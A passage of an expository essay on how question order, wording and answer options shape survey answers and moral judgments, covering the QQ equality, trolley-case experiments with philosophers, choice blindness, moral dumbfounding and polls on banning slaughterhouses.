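The middle rows show respondents who trusted one man but not the other. Their unrounded shares add up to 0.221 when the Clinton question came first and 0.225 when the Gore question came first. The order changed the share who trusted both men and the share who trusted neither by about 7 points each, but hardly changed the share who trusted only one.

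A single poll is a weak test of the equality. With samples of this size, the difference between the two disagreement rates has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so a poll would miss a true difference of 5 points more often than not. In Wang and Busemeyer's own laboratory experiment on racial hostility, the rates were 35% and 28%, but with just over 100 people in each order, the difference was not statistically significant.

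Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 72 datasets, most of them national surveys, in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. If the equality holds, when changing the order of the questions raises the share who say yes to both, it should lower the share who say no to both by the same amount. Across the datasets, the two changes had a correlation of −0.82.

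The fairest test used all 66 available Pew Research Center surveys from the previous decade that had varied the order of two questions, so it included surveys whether or not the order had mattered. *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* (Costello and Watts) reprints the results. Order effects as large as those observed would be very unlikely if order made no difference (p = 0.0004). The departures from the equality were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.46).

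Many of these surveys are weak tests of the equality, because the two disagreement rates can't differ much when the order hardly affects the answers. Only 17 of the 72 datasets had order effects above 0.10 on the researchers' measure. In those, the two rates stayed close even where the order effects were large. The equality is probably a good approximation for questions asked with nothing in between. It failed badly in the Hall of Fame poll, where the disagreement rate was 34% in one order and 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer attribute the failure to the background information, which their theory does not cover. Their explanation is sensible, but they gave it more than ten years after the poll.

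### The quantum model on a sheet of paper

The equality came from a theory that uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics, but the basic idea can be understood without physics. On a sheet of paper, an arrow one unit long represents what a person thinks about politicians. Two lines at right angles, drawn from the base of the arrow, represent the answers "yes, Clinton is honest" and "no". A second pair, turned at an angle to the first, represents the same answers for Gore.

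The chance of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's perpendicular projection onto the line for that answer. By Pythagoras's theorem, the chances of yes and no add up to 1. When the person answers, the arrow moves onto the line for the answer they chose, and it starts from there for the next question.

In Wang and Busemeyer's example, the arrow gives Clinton a 70% chance of a yes when he is asked about first, and Gore a 96% chance when he is. The two pairs of lines are 45 degrees apart, so after any answer about one man, the arrow lies halfway between yes and no for the other, and the second answer is always 50–50. Being asked about second therefore lowers Clinton's chance of a yes from 70% to 50% and Gore's from 96% to 50%, and the gap between them disappears. The two answers disagree half the time in either order.

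The equality holds in this drawing at any angle. The chance of going from "yes" on one question to "no" on the other depends only on the angle between the lines, which is the same in both directions.

But the flat drawing is too simple for the real poll. It implies that people are equally likely to change their answer on the second question, whatever they answered on the first. Among those who were asked about Clinton first, 8% of those who trusted him did not trust Gore, while 38% of those who did not trust him did trust Gore. Wang and Busemeyer's full model uses more dimensions, so that a plane or something larger can represent an answer, and they prove that the equality still holds.

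In this theory, a person usually has no definite answer until they give one. Wang told the news service Inside Science that opinions about complex issues are not hard-wired and that people put them together according to the situation. But under the theory, someone can also be certain about Clinton, with the arrow exactly on a line, and lose that certainty by answering a question about Gore. So even if the theory is right, an order effect doesn't show that the person had no opinion at the start.

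Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, raised a difficulty for quantum models of order effects. On many subjects, people who answer one question, then another, then the first again can be expected to give the same answer both times. The standard quantum rules can't produce both this stability and an order effect for the same pair of questions. Busemeyer, a co-author of that paper, later defended the theory with Wang in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017). They asked 325 people about 12 sets of issues in this A-B-A sequence and reported that answers to the repeated question became uncertain, as the theory predicts. This is not strong support for quantum rules in particular, because Jenke and King's respondents often changed their answers when a choice came up again within minutes, and there are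 simpler explanations for that.

### A simpler way to get the same equality

Wang and Busemeyer argued that ordinary probability models do not generally satisfy the equality, so data that satisfied it favoured their own model. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that people's answers would also satisfy it exactly if they followed an ordinary habit. With this habit, people repeat their first answer a fixed share of the time when asked the second question, and otherwise answer the second question as they would have if it had come first.

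Take two questions that get 40% and 70% yes when they come first, and suppose people repeat themselves half the time. If nobody repeated, and answers to one question had no connection with answers to the other, the two answers would disagree in 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 54% of cases. Reversing the order only changes which question one writes down first, so the figure is still 54%. A repeated answer never disagrees with the first, so repetition halves the figure to 27% in both orders. The order effect is large all the same, because each question gets 55% yes in second place. In general, if u and v are the shares who say yes to each question when it comes first, and r is the chance of repeating, then in either order:

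disagreement = (1 − r) × [u(1 − v) + (1 − u)v]

In the real poll, people's views of Clinton and Gore were surely correlated before anyone asked. Kang also proves that if each kind of person satisfies the equality, a mixture of them does too, as long as the mixture is the same in both question orders. Random assignment makes the mixtures nearly the same. So the poll might have contained Clinton supporters and opponents, with each group having its own chances of trusting either man, and both groups repeating their first answer a third of the time. Repetition would then shift each man's trust rating by a third of the 23-point gap in the table, or about 8 points. Clinton's rose by 5 points and Gore's fell by 9, both within sampling error of 8.

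The proof shows that the equality can't identify the quantum model as the cause, but it doesn't show that repetition is the cause. Repetition of this kind can only bring two percentages closer together, so by itself it can't produce Moore's other three patterns. Kang also notes that Wang and colleagues had already considered a similar model. That model predicts larger order effects for pairs of questions whose percentages are further apart when each is asked first, but in their data the predicted and actual effects had a correlation of only 0.04.

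Costello and Watts offer another non-quantum explanation, in which people estimate probabilities correctly apart from random noise and the first question primes the second. They argue that this explains the QQ equality and also two regularities in people's probability estimates that the quantum model can't explain. One is that people's estimates for A and for B have, on average, the same sum as their estimates for "A and B" and for "A or B". Probability theory requires the two sums to be equal, but the same people make systematic errors in other estimates.

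Whichever explanation is right, we can't use the equality to work out how many respondents had a prior opinion. People with fixed views on both questions satisfy it, and so do people who say yes to everything, because both groups give the same two answers in either order. People who toss a coin for each answer also satisfy it, because they say yes to one question and no to the other half the time in either order. Any mixture of these groups would satisfy it too.

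### Order effects and prior opinions

Marta agrees with the statement about rivers wherever it appears in the survey, while Daniel's answer may depend on what the earlier question brought to mind. Ruth's answer may also change with the order. If she supports the law mainly because she wants clean water, and the survey has just asked whether courts should be able to order polluters to clean up a river, she may take "legal rights of its own" to mean something more than court-ordered cleanup, and disagree. Her opinion has not changed since she argued with her brother, but she now understands the question differently.

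If changing the order of questions makes no difference to the results, respondents may have firm views, but they may also be agreeing with everything or answering at random. The earlier question may also have been unrelated to the later one, or it may have moved equal numbers of people in opposite directions. A large order effect is some evidence that respondents paid attention to the content of the questions, unless they were only repeating their first answer.

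Researchers can test whether an order effect came from a change in the question's meaning by stating the meaning in the question. For instance, they can ask about a married woman who wants no more children "and whose baby is expected to be healthy". If the effect then disappears, the order had probably changed what people thought the question covered, and their opinions may have been firm all along. If the effect remains, the earlier question probably changed the standard they used or the considerations they had in mind. Asking people afterwards what they took the question to mean would be a useful check, although Bishop's experiment suggests that they may not mention everything.

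## Order, wording and answer options in moral dilemmas

In the abortion surveys, an earlier question may have changed how people interpreted a later one. Moral dilemmas reduce this problem because researchers can specify what someone does and who lives or dies, then change only the order of the cases, the wording or the answer options. If people's responses still change, differing interpretations are a less likely explanation.

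### The trolley cases

Many of these experiments use versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can save them by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but people judge pushing more harshly. Some philosophers justify the difference with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect of saving them.

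Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, described dilemmas to half of their participants in terms of killing and to the other half in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced people's answers. In Switch, more people agreed with diverting the trolley when diverting it was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one.

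In a second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill changed the order of the dilemmas. Order influenced the answers when all the dilemmas were of one kind, but it had no major effect in two other series. To explain why order matters only sometimes, Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argued that it affects judgments only of actions that people normally accept, and only straight after an action that people reject. In their experiment, 32% of people said that a man should not divert the trolley when the cases ran from the most acceptable to the least, compared with 68% when the cases ran the other way. For pushing someone off the bridge, the shares who objected were 76% and 80%. Only 25 people saw each order, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on judgments about pushing.

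The word people use to give their verdict also affects the results. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports that people who read the same 15 stories were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words differ in meaning, since someone can do wrong through an honest mistake and deserve no blame. A survey could therefore get different figures for how many people condemn an act, depending on the word it used, without anyone being inconsistent.

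### Professional philosophers

Most people in these experiments have probably never considered the cases before, so they construct their answers on the spot. Many philosophers have read about the same cases for years and taught them to students. Some philosophers therefore dismissed the early results, arguing that experts need not make the same mistakes as untrained people. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the website Daily Nous, calls this the "expertise defense". Philosophers are also useful for studying prior opinions because they are much more likely than most people to have one about trolley cases.

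Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. They used trolley cases, pairs that contrasted harmful actions with harmful omissions, and pairs in which two people behaved identically but only one, by bad luck, caused harm. Order effects were about the same size in all three groups. The order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Of the philosophers who saw the side-effect cases first, 62% accepted the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw them second.

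Three years later, in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) reported a larger experiment designed to give expertise every chance to help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or a version called Drop, in random order. In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person through a trapdoor into the path of a runaway boxcar. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither good nor bad.

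| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Order affected Switch most, as Wiegmann and colleagues would expect, moving its average rating from the good side of the scale to just past neutral. But ratings of Push and Drop also shifted, so their rule describes a tendency rather than a strict limit.

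Order also influenced whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% gave Switch and Push the same rating, compared with 45% when it came second. Order effects on this measure appeared smaller among philosophers than among other academics, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups did not detectably differ on the ratings themselves.

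The study also tested the effect of wording with a problem that Tversky and Kahneman made famous in 1981. A disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read this version, and others read the equivalent statement that 600 people would die under the first programme. In this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of philosophers chose the risky option when the wording was about deaths, and 32% when it was about lives saved. Among the other academics, the shares were 83% and 43%.

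Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case. They spent about twice as long on the trolley cases as the other participants. Fewer of them gave both trolley cases the same rating (39%, compared with 54%), so reflection changed their answers, but it did not reduce the effects of order or wording.

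After answering, 40% of the philosophers said they had already held a stable opinion on the trolley problem and double effect. The order effects were no smaller among them or among those who claimed expertise, and if anything looked larger. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shares for the remaining philosophers were 42% and 52%.

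These comparisons among philosophers could reliably detect only large differences. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's calculations imply that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the order effect, measured in odds, was roughly three to five times as large in one group as in the other. A stable opinion could therefore reduce order effects somewhat without the study detecting it. It is unlikely to eliminate them, because the observed differences were in the opposite direction.

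The philosophers may also have had stable opinions on a slightly different question from the one the study asked. Someone may have decided long ago that it is permissible to divert the trolley but not to push the man, without considering whether diverting it deserves a 3 or a 4. That person then constructs part of the rating when asked, much like people who were certain about abortion in general but not about one particular case. This explanation works less well for people who gave both cases the same rating, because a convinced defender of double effect should rate pushing as worse whichever case comes first.

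In the second study, 59% of philosophers supported the doctrine itself when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, so the 16-point effect of the first study did not reappear. The second study differed from the first in several ways, including the reflection exercise and the questions about disasters in between, and any of these could explain the change.

### How many people change their judgment

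*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) estimates how often a change of wording or order changes a person's moral judgment. In one experiment it discusses, participants read about a man who lies to sell a car with a likely defect. When they first read about him lying to a stranger and later about him lying to a friend, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. In the reverse order, 66% did. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton concludes that a person picked at random has a 78% chance of giving the same judgment in either order. She did the same calculation for a range of published experiments, most of them on order. Among those with a significant effect, an average of 80% of judgments would have stayed the same.

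As in any split-ballot experiment, subtracting one percentage from the other gives only the minimum share of people whose judgment changes. This is the true share if nobody moves against the trend, as Demaree-Cotton assumes. In the car experiment, 12% of respondents did not rate the lie to the friend as worse in the first order, and 34% did not in the second, so the minimum is 22%. If nobody would give this answer in both orders, the share is 46%.

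The same calculation gives the lowest and highest possible shares for some of the other results:

| Judgment | Shares in the two versions | Lowest share who would change | Highest share who would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% and 66% | 22% | 46% |
| Switch and Push deserve the same rating | 45% and 24% | 21% | 69% |
| The doctrine of double effect is correct (philosophers, 2012) | 62% and 46% | 16% | 92% |
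| The risky programme is better (philosophers, 2015) | 79% and 32% | 47% | 89% |

The highest shares are unlikely, since they require large numbers of people to react in opposite ways to the same change. Still, Demaree-Cotton's 80% is an upper limit on the share that stayed the same in those experiments, not an estimate of it. But her average also leaves out the experiments that found no significant effect, which makes judgments look less stable than they are.

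McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object to Demaree-Cotton's method for a similar reason, and add that the method hides differences between people. A 20-point shift could mean that a fifth of people always follow the wording, or that everyone follows it a fifth of the time. Demaree-Cotton raises this point herself and suspects that the truth is somewhere in between.

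McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that described moral choices in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. In the experiments that showed each version to different people, the average effect was 0.50, or a gap of about 20 percentage points between the two versions if opinion is close to evenly divided. But effects were larger in small studies than in big ones, and a suspicious number of results only just reached statistical significance. This suggests that studies with weak effects often went unpublished. Correcting for these missing studies reduced the average to 0.22, or a gap of about 9 points.

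The corrected figure should not replace the results for each kind of case. The disease problem and variations on it supplied about 85% of the effects in the analysis, so the average is weak evidence about other moral questions. The correction may also be too large for the disease problem itself. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found gaps of 40 points or more in a sample of over 1,300 people, and their result doesn't depend on the small studies that caused the concern.

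The two reviews also hardly overlap, so the figures in one cannot refute those in the other. McDonald and colleagues did not count order effects, which make up most of Demaree-Cotton's evidence. She left out the disease problem because respondents are asked which programme they favour, not which is morally right.

Researchers have to show the same person both versions of a dilemma to find out whose answers change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They argue that experiments with separate groups can't accurately measure how far framing affects moral judgments, and they conclude that their own results strengthen the case against the reliability of some of these judgments. Such studies are still rare. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that used this design, compared with 86 that used separate groups.

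People who see both versions may notice that the two descriptions match and repeat their first answer to be consistent, which hides the effect. Something like this may have happened in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, where people's second answers leaned towards the wording they had seen first, even though the second disaster was different. A long gap between the versions would help people forget, but researchers would then need to know how often people change their judgment of an unchanged dilemma. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) say in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that the field has relatively neglected this question.

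### Which action is worse depends on the task

Researchers can also keep the description the same and change the kind of response they ask for. In the experiments on bets and road safety, this reversed people's preferences. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) also found reversals in moral judgments in *Moral preference reversals*, which reports six studies with 719 participants in total.

In one study, participants judged two actions. In one, a person directly kills someone to save many others. In the other, a person causes a death indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, and saves only a few. Participants rated the direct killing as morally worse when they judged each action on its own, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two side by side. This reversal occurred whether different people did each task or the same people did both.

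A likely reason is that people find it hard to judge a number without another to compare it with. Someone who reads only about the direct killing can see that it is violent, but can't easily tell whether the number of people it saves is large. That number is much easier to judge beside an action that saves only a few.

Landy and colleagues also used a matching task, in which people fill in a missing figure, as in the road safety experiment. People's answers favored the direct killing that saved many more often in matching than when people chose between the actions or rated them. Filling in a figure probably draws attention to numbers, while choosing draws attention to the reason that seems most important, here perhaps that one should not kill with one's own hands. The results also held when the same people did the different tasks, and how much a person's answers reversed between tasks was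 related to how much they trusted their intuition.

The studies averaged about 120 people each, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But a complete reversal is harder to dismiss than a shift on a scale. If people had only used the scale's numbers differently from one task to the next, their ratings of both actions would have moved together and kept the same order. Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments in the moment. The participants may well have had firm views about killing and about saving lives, but the task influenced how much each view affected their judgments.

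### Choosing whom a car should spare

The answer options can also decide the main result of a moral survey. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world through an online game. Each scene showed a driverless car whose brakes had failed, and players had to choose which of two groups it should spare. They mostly spared people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They also showed weaker preferences for women over men and for people of high social status over people of low status.

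Players in the Moral Machine experiment chose whose lives a self-driving car should spare, but they could not answer that gender, age and status should play no part. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added an option to treat the lives alike. Most people then wanted cars to ignore these differences. Bigman and Gray concluded that the forced choice had produced the apparent preference for treating lives unequally.

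A defender of the Moral Machine can answer that a forced choice does not push people towards either option. Players with no preference between sparing a child and sparing an old man could have picked at random, and their answers would have cancelled out. A clear majority for sparing the child means something inclined people that way, even if they would rather not have had to choose.

The same people could produce both results. Suppose 80 out of 100 choose equal treatment when it is offered, 15 would spare the child and 5 the old man. Without the equal option, the 80 have to choose whom to spare, and perhaps 60 of them choose the child. The first survey would show that 80% want all lives treated alike, and the second that 75% want to spare the young. The majority for trade agreements in Cobb and Nance's survey appeared in much the same way.

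The survey with an equal option shows whether people think a car should take age into account at all, while the forced choice shows which life they would save if it did. Someone writing rules for cars needs the first answer before the second is useful. But the equal option has weaknesses too. It lets people avoid an unpleasant decision, sounds fair to anyone who reads it quickly, and leaves open what the car should do. A car that cannot spare both people might treat them alike by staying in its lane or by choosing at random. A survey that spelled out these alternatives might find less support for equality, or at least less agreement about what it requires.

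### Unstable verdicts and moral knowledge

Philosophers also use these experiments to assess whether moral judgments are reliable. They use "reliable" to mean usually correct, whereas survey researchers use it to mean having little measurement error. Moral intuitionists hold that some moral judgments are justified without a supporting argument. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the meta-analysis and the studies with Rehren, argues that framing effects undermine this view. If someone would call diverting the trolley wrong under one description and right under another, at least one of those judgments is mistaken, even if nobody can say which. If this happens often, people need independent reasons to trust such judgments.

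Demaree-Cotton accepts that frequent error would be a problem but denies that the experiments have found it. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unacceptable risk is a 45% chance of being wrong. Demaree-Cotton replies that if wording or order determines only about 20% of judgments, the rest are stable enough to justify at least some initial trust.

That reply is weaker if 20% is a minimum. Real situations can also combine several influences. If three of them each had an independent 20% chance of determining a judgment, the chance that none did would be 0.8³, or about 51%. Demaree-Cotton points out that nobody had studied how such influences combine, so this figure may be too pessimistic. Framing experiments can reveal some errors, but they cannot show that the remaining judgments are correct, because a judgment can be both stable and wrong.

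How much error is acceptable also depends on the consequences, and researchers cannot determine that limit by experiment. McDonald and colleagues note that a small risk may be acceptable in a hypothetical case but unacceptable when a mistake could break up a family or deepen a political conflict.

Another defence is that the two descriptions may not be equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If so, it makes sense to choose the certain programme in the first case and to gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Experts should have known that the numbers were exact. If Mandel were right, the wording should also have affected both problems equally, but it affected the second less.

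Demaree-Cotton also expects framing to matter less outside the laboratory, because experiments use strange and difficult cases on which few people have strong views. This is plausible for extreme cases, such as torturing a child, but less convincing for contested ones. She mentions abortion as an issue on which strong attitudes reduce framing effects. However, Krosnick and Schuman found that question order affected even people who were very certain of their views on abortion.

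More support for the intuitionists comes from a 2018 study in which the philosopher James Andow asked people whether particular facts counted for or against an action, instead of asking for an overall verdict. One statement was that the death of an innocent bystander counts against pushing him. The order of the cases and a change from "you" to a named person each had at most a slight effect on the answers. However, in one experiment only 72% agreed with the statement about the bystander, which is awkward for anyone who considers it self-evident.

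Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that some people had taken the statement to mean that pushing is wrong overall. He repeated two of the experiments with additions to prevent this misreading, and agreement rose to about 90%. A similar share correctly answered a simple logic puzzle about which of three men is shortest, so carelessness may explain much of the remaining disagreement. A habit of agreeing could also have raised the figure. Asking a separate group whether the bystander's death counts in favour of pushing him would be a good check.

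If the result holds up, people's views on which facts matter in a trolley case are widely shared and stable, but their verdicts depend on how they weigh those facts when asked, as Zaller and Feldman's model would predict. This would support intuitionists who claim only that people can recognise moral reasons, but not those who trust immediate verdicts about what to do. It also suggests that surveys may get steadier answers by asking which considerations count than by asking for a verdict, although people who accept all the same considerations can still disagree about whether to divert the trolley.

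## Evidence from asking for reasons, giving information and altering recorded answers

Researchers have tested how firmly people hold their survey answers by challenging their reasons, telling them more about a proposal, and secretly reversing answers they had recorded. If an interviewer gave Ruth's questionnaire back to her with one answer reversed, so that she seemed to oppose legal rights for rivers, she would probably say there had been a mistake, while Marta might not notice such a change in hers.

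### Answers that changed on the page

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a method borrowed from stage magic. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked each to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

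Some of the statements were on a slip of paper that the researchers had lightly glued to the first page. When people folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of it and exposed the opposite statements underneath. "Forbidden" became "permitted", for example, while the person's rating stayed the same. The experimenter then asked people to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

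For 47% of the reversals, participants either corrected the answer or said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Those who noticed a reversal usually thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected a trick. In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged transcripts of the explanations. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that at least one explanation supported the opposite of the person's original view.

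Many of these people had given more than mild answers. The reversals they missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals.

People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing that their answers had been reversed. But they were asked about their moral opinions in general, and someone can hold strong ones without having a view on email surveillance. People were more likely to notice a reversal if they had rated that particular statement strongly, especially if it was about an issue in the news. But reversing an extreme answer also moves it further, which makes the change easier to spot, so this is not clear evidence that firm opinions help people notice.

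### Politeness, memory and lasting effects

Some people may have noticed that their answers had been altered and been too polite to say so. Hall and colleagues reply that they had promised not to judge anyone's opinions, and that misreading a form is an easy mistake to admit. Afterwards the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions and finally revealed the trick. This let anyone who felt embarrassed claim to have suspected something, but most people seemed surprised.

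That makes politeness an unlikely explanation for most of the results, though it may explain some. After people read out a reversed statement, the experimenter summed up their position aloud, so anyone who wanted to correct it had to contradict the experimenter. In the first experiment of this kind, people chose the more attractive of two faces, then were shown the face they had rejected and asked to explain their choice. They missed 87% of the switches at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. *Magic on the Menu* mentions that this trick works better with an experimenter present than on a computer screen.

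Researchers call the effect choice blindness, and Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that others have replicated it in a variety of domains. The most useful follow-up for surveys is by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, who altered people's answers to political questions in 2018 and asked the same questions again a week later. People corrected only about half of the alterations, and their later answers had shifted towards the altered ones. The shift was considerably larger among people who had argued for the altered answer. Politeness in the first interview would not easily explain the shift a week later.

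Memory is a more serious difficulty. To notice a reversal, people have to read the new statement carefully and see that it conflicts with their rating, although only a word or two may have changed. Their own mark on the paper is also good evidence of what they think, so it is reasonable to trust it over a vague memory. Researchers could estimate how much these problems matter by also reversing a few factual statements, such as whether the person has a driving licence. If people missed many of those too, the missed moral reversals would be weaker evidence about their opinions.

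Hall and colleagues consider using the trick to test whether an attitude is real, but they are reluctant to conclude that half of Sweden has no views on the most prominent moral issues in the news. A less drastic explanation for the arguments people gave is that someone can see reasons on both sides of a question and still hold a view. Daniel sees reasons on both sides of the question about rivers. If his questionnaire showed him opposing the idea, he could talk sincerely about farmers and expensive court cases while still holding his principle about protecting the defenceless.

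### Judgments without reasons

The people in the park gave reasons for views they had not expressed, whereas the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues found people who kept a moral view after running out of reasons for it. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes their unpublished experiment with students at the University of Virginia. The students considered stories including one about incest between a brother and sister and one about cannibalism. For comparison, they also considered whether a man should steal to save the life of someone he loves, where the researchers expected them to weigh the arguments.

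Haidt and his colleagues wrote the incest story so that nobody came to harm. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* explains that whenever a student mentioned a harm, such as deformed children, the experimenter pointed to a detail that ruled it out, such as the siblings' use of contraception. Eventually the students stopped offering reasons, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. *Just wrong?* summarises the classic interpretation, that moral dumbfounding shows moral judgments come from intuition or emotion and not from reasoning.

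Edward Royzman and his colleagues challenged this interpretation in 2015. They found that many people did not believe the story's premise that the siblings' actions were harmless. These people had a reason for their judgment, but the experimenter had refused to accept it. Others thought incest was wrong solely because it broke a moral rule. After Royzman's team excluded everyone who endorsed either reason, almost no dumbfounded participants remained.

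Cillian McHugh and his colleagues replied in 2020 that agreeing with a reason a researcher offers is weak evidence that the judgment depended on it. They excluded only people who had also mentioned the reason themselves and, in later studies, had applied it consistently, for example to contact sports, which can also cause harm. Few people met this standard, and the researchers again found dumbfounding.

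McHugh's first requirement is sensible, because someone like Marta will accept almost any reason a researcher offers. The second may be too strict, because a person can think that the risk of harm makes incest wrong and still accept a risk of harm in rugby, where players gain something they value. Estimates of how common dumbfounding is therefore depend partly on how good a reason has to be before researchers count it.

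Even if dumbfounding is common, it doesn't show that people lacked an opinion. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, a theory paper by McHugh's group, points out that people rarely discuss taboo acts. They learn that incest is wrong, perhaps with an expression of disgust, and then change the subject. They develop a very stable judgment but get no practice in defending it. That judgment is a prior opinion, and it may be older and firmer than many that people can defend well.

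Similarly, Ruth may remember deciding in favour of the river's rights two years ago but have forgotten most of the argument with her brother. A researcher who kept only answers with good reasons might discard hers and keep those of people in the Swedish park who argued fluently for views they had rejected minutes earlier.

### Banning slaughterhouses

Telling people more about a proposal can change a survey result much more than asking them for reasons does. In the *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017), 1,094 American adults rated the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" in October 2017, using a six-point scale with a separate "No opinion" option. Of those who gave an opinion, 47% agreed, which is about 42% of all respondents. But 97.5% of those with an opinion agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what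 to do, so nearly everyone who supported the ban must have agreed with that statement too.

Animal advocates took the result as a sign that they could make bolder demands. Norwood and Murray, two researchers at Oklahoma State University, thought the figure "frankly seemed outrageous" and repeated the survey almost exactly. Their *Food Demand Survey* (2018) also found that 47% supported the ban, although only about 5.5% of respondents said they were vegetarian or vegan.

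Norwood and Murray then asked the supporters whether they had been aware that slaughterhouses are where livestock become meat, "such that, without them, you would not be able to consume meat". About 27% said no. Counting those people as opponents would still leave support at 34%. But people may not like to admit that they misunderstood a question, so the true share who were unaware may be higher. The researchers also did not ask whether anyone wanted to change their answer, so the survey does not show whether people who had not known still supported the ban, or whether people who had known stopped supporting it after being reminded.

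A habit of agreeing explains only part of the support for banning slaughterhouses. The next statement in the 2017 survey proposed a ban on animal farming, which would also end the supply of ordinary meat, and 32.5% of those with an opinion agreed. People who agree with everything would have supported both bans, so they can't explain why support for the slaughterhouse ban was 15 percentage points higher. The extra supporters were probably reacting to the word "slaughterhouse".

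Question order was another possible cause, because earlier statements were about animals' pain and people's discomfort with the food industry. Britton and Norwood (2022), in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, randomised the order in a survey of over 2,300 people and found that it had a very small effect. About half the respondents saw versions that spelled out a consequence, such as "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat", and agreement with these was lower. The added words give information, but agreeing with them also means making a personal promise. Someone might support a ban for everyone without being willing to give up meat alone.

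Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* describes two surveys that the think tank ran in 2022. Respondents read that some members of Congress wanted to ban slaughterhouses, defined as places "where farmed animals are killed to then be sold as meat". They also read that supporters of the ban say killing animals is wrong and can't be humane, while opponents say that people have a right to eat meat, that current practices are humane and keep meat affordable, and that a ban isn't needed to prevent inhumane killing. Respondents could choose "Support", "Oppose" or "Don't know". In the first survey, a random half also had to explain their answer.

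| Survey | What respondents saw | Support for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis, 2017 | The short statement | 47% of those with an opinion, about 42% of everyone |
| Norwood and Murray, 2018 | The short statement, then a question about what slaughterhouses are | 47%, or 34% without those who said they had not known |
| Rethink Priorities, first survey, 2022 | A definition and arguments from both sides | 20% |
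| Rethink Priorities, first survey, 2022 | The same, with a request for reasons | 8% |
| Rethink Priorities, second survey, 2022 | The same, with a request for reasons | 16% |

Asking for reasons may have reduced support, but the evidence is uncertain. The 20% and 8% figures are weighted to match the population, and both have wide margins of error. Without weights they are 16.5% and 11.5%, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The second survey, with almost 2,700 respondents, also asked for reasons, yet support was twice as high as among those who gave reasons in the first survey. Rethink Priorities suggests that the second survey's many other questions about animals may have made people more sympathetic.

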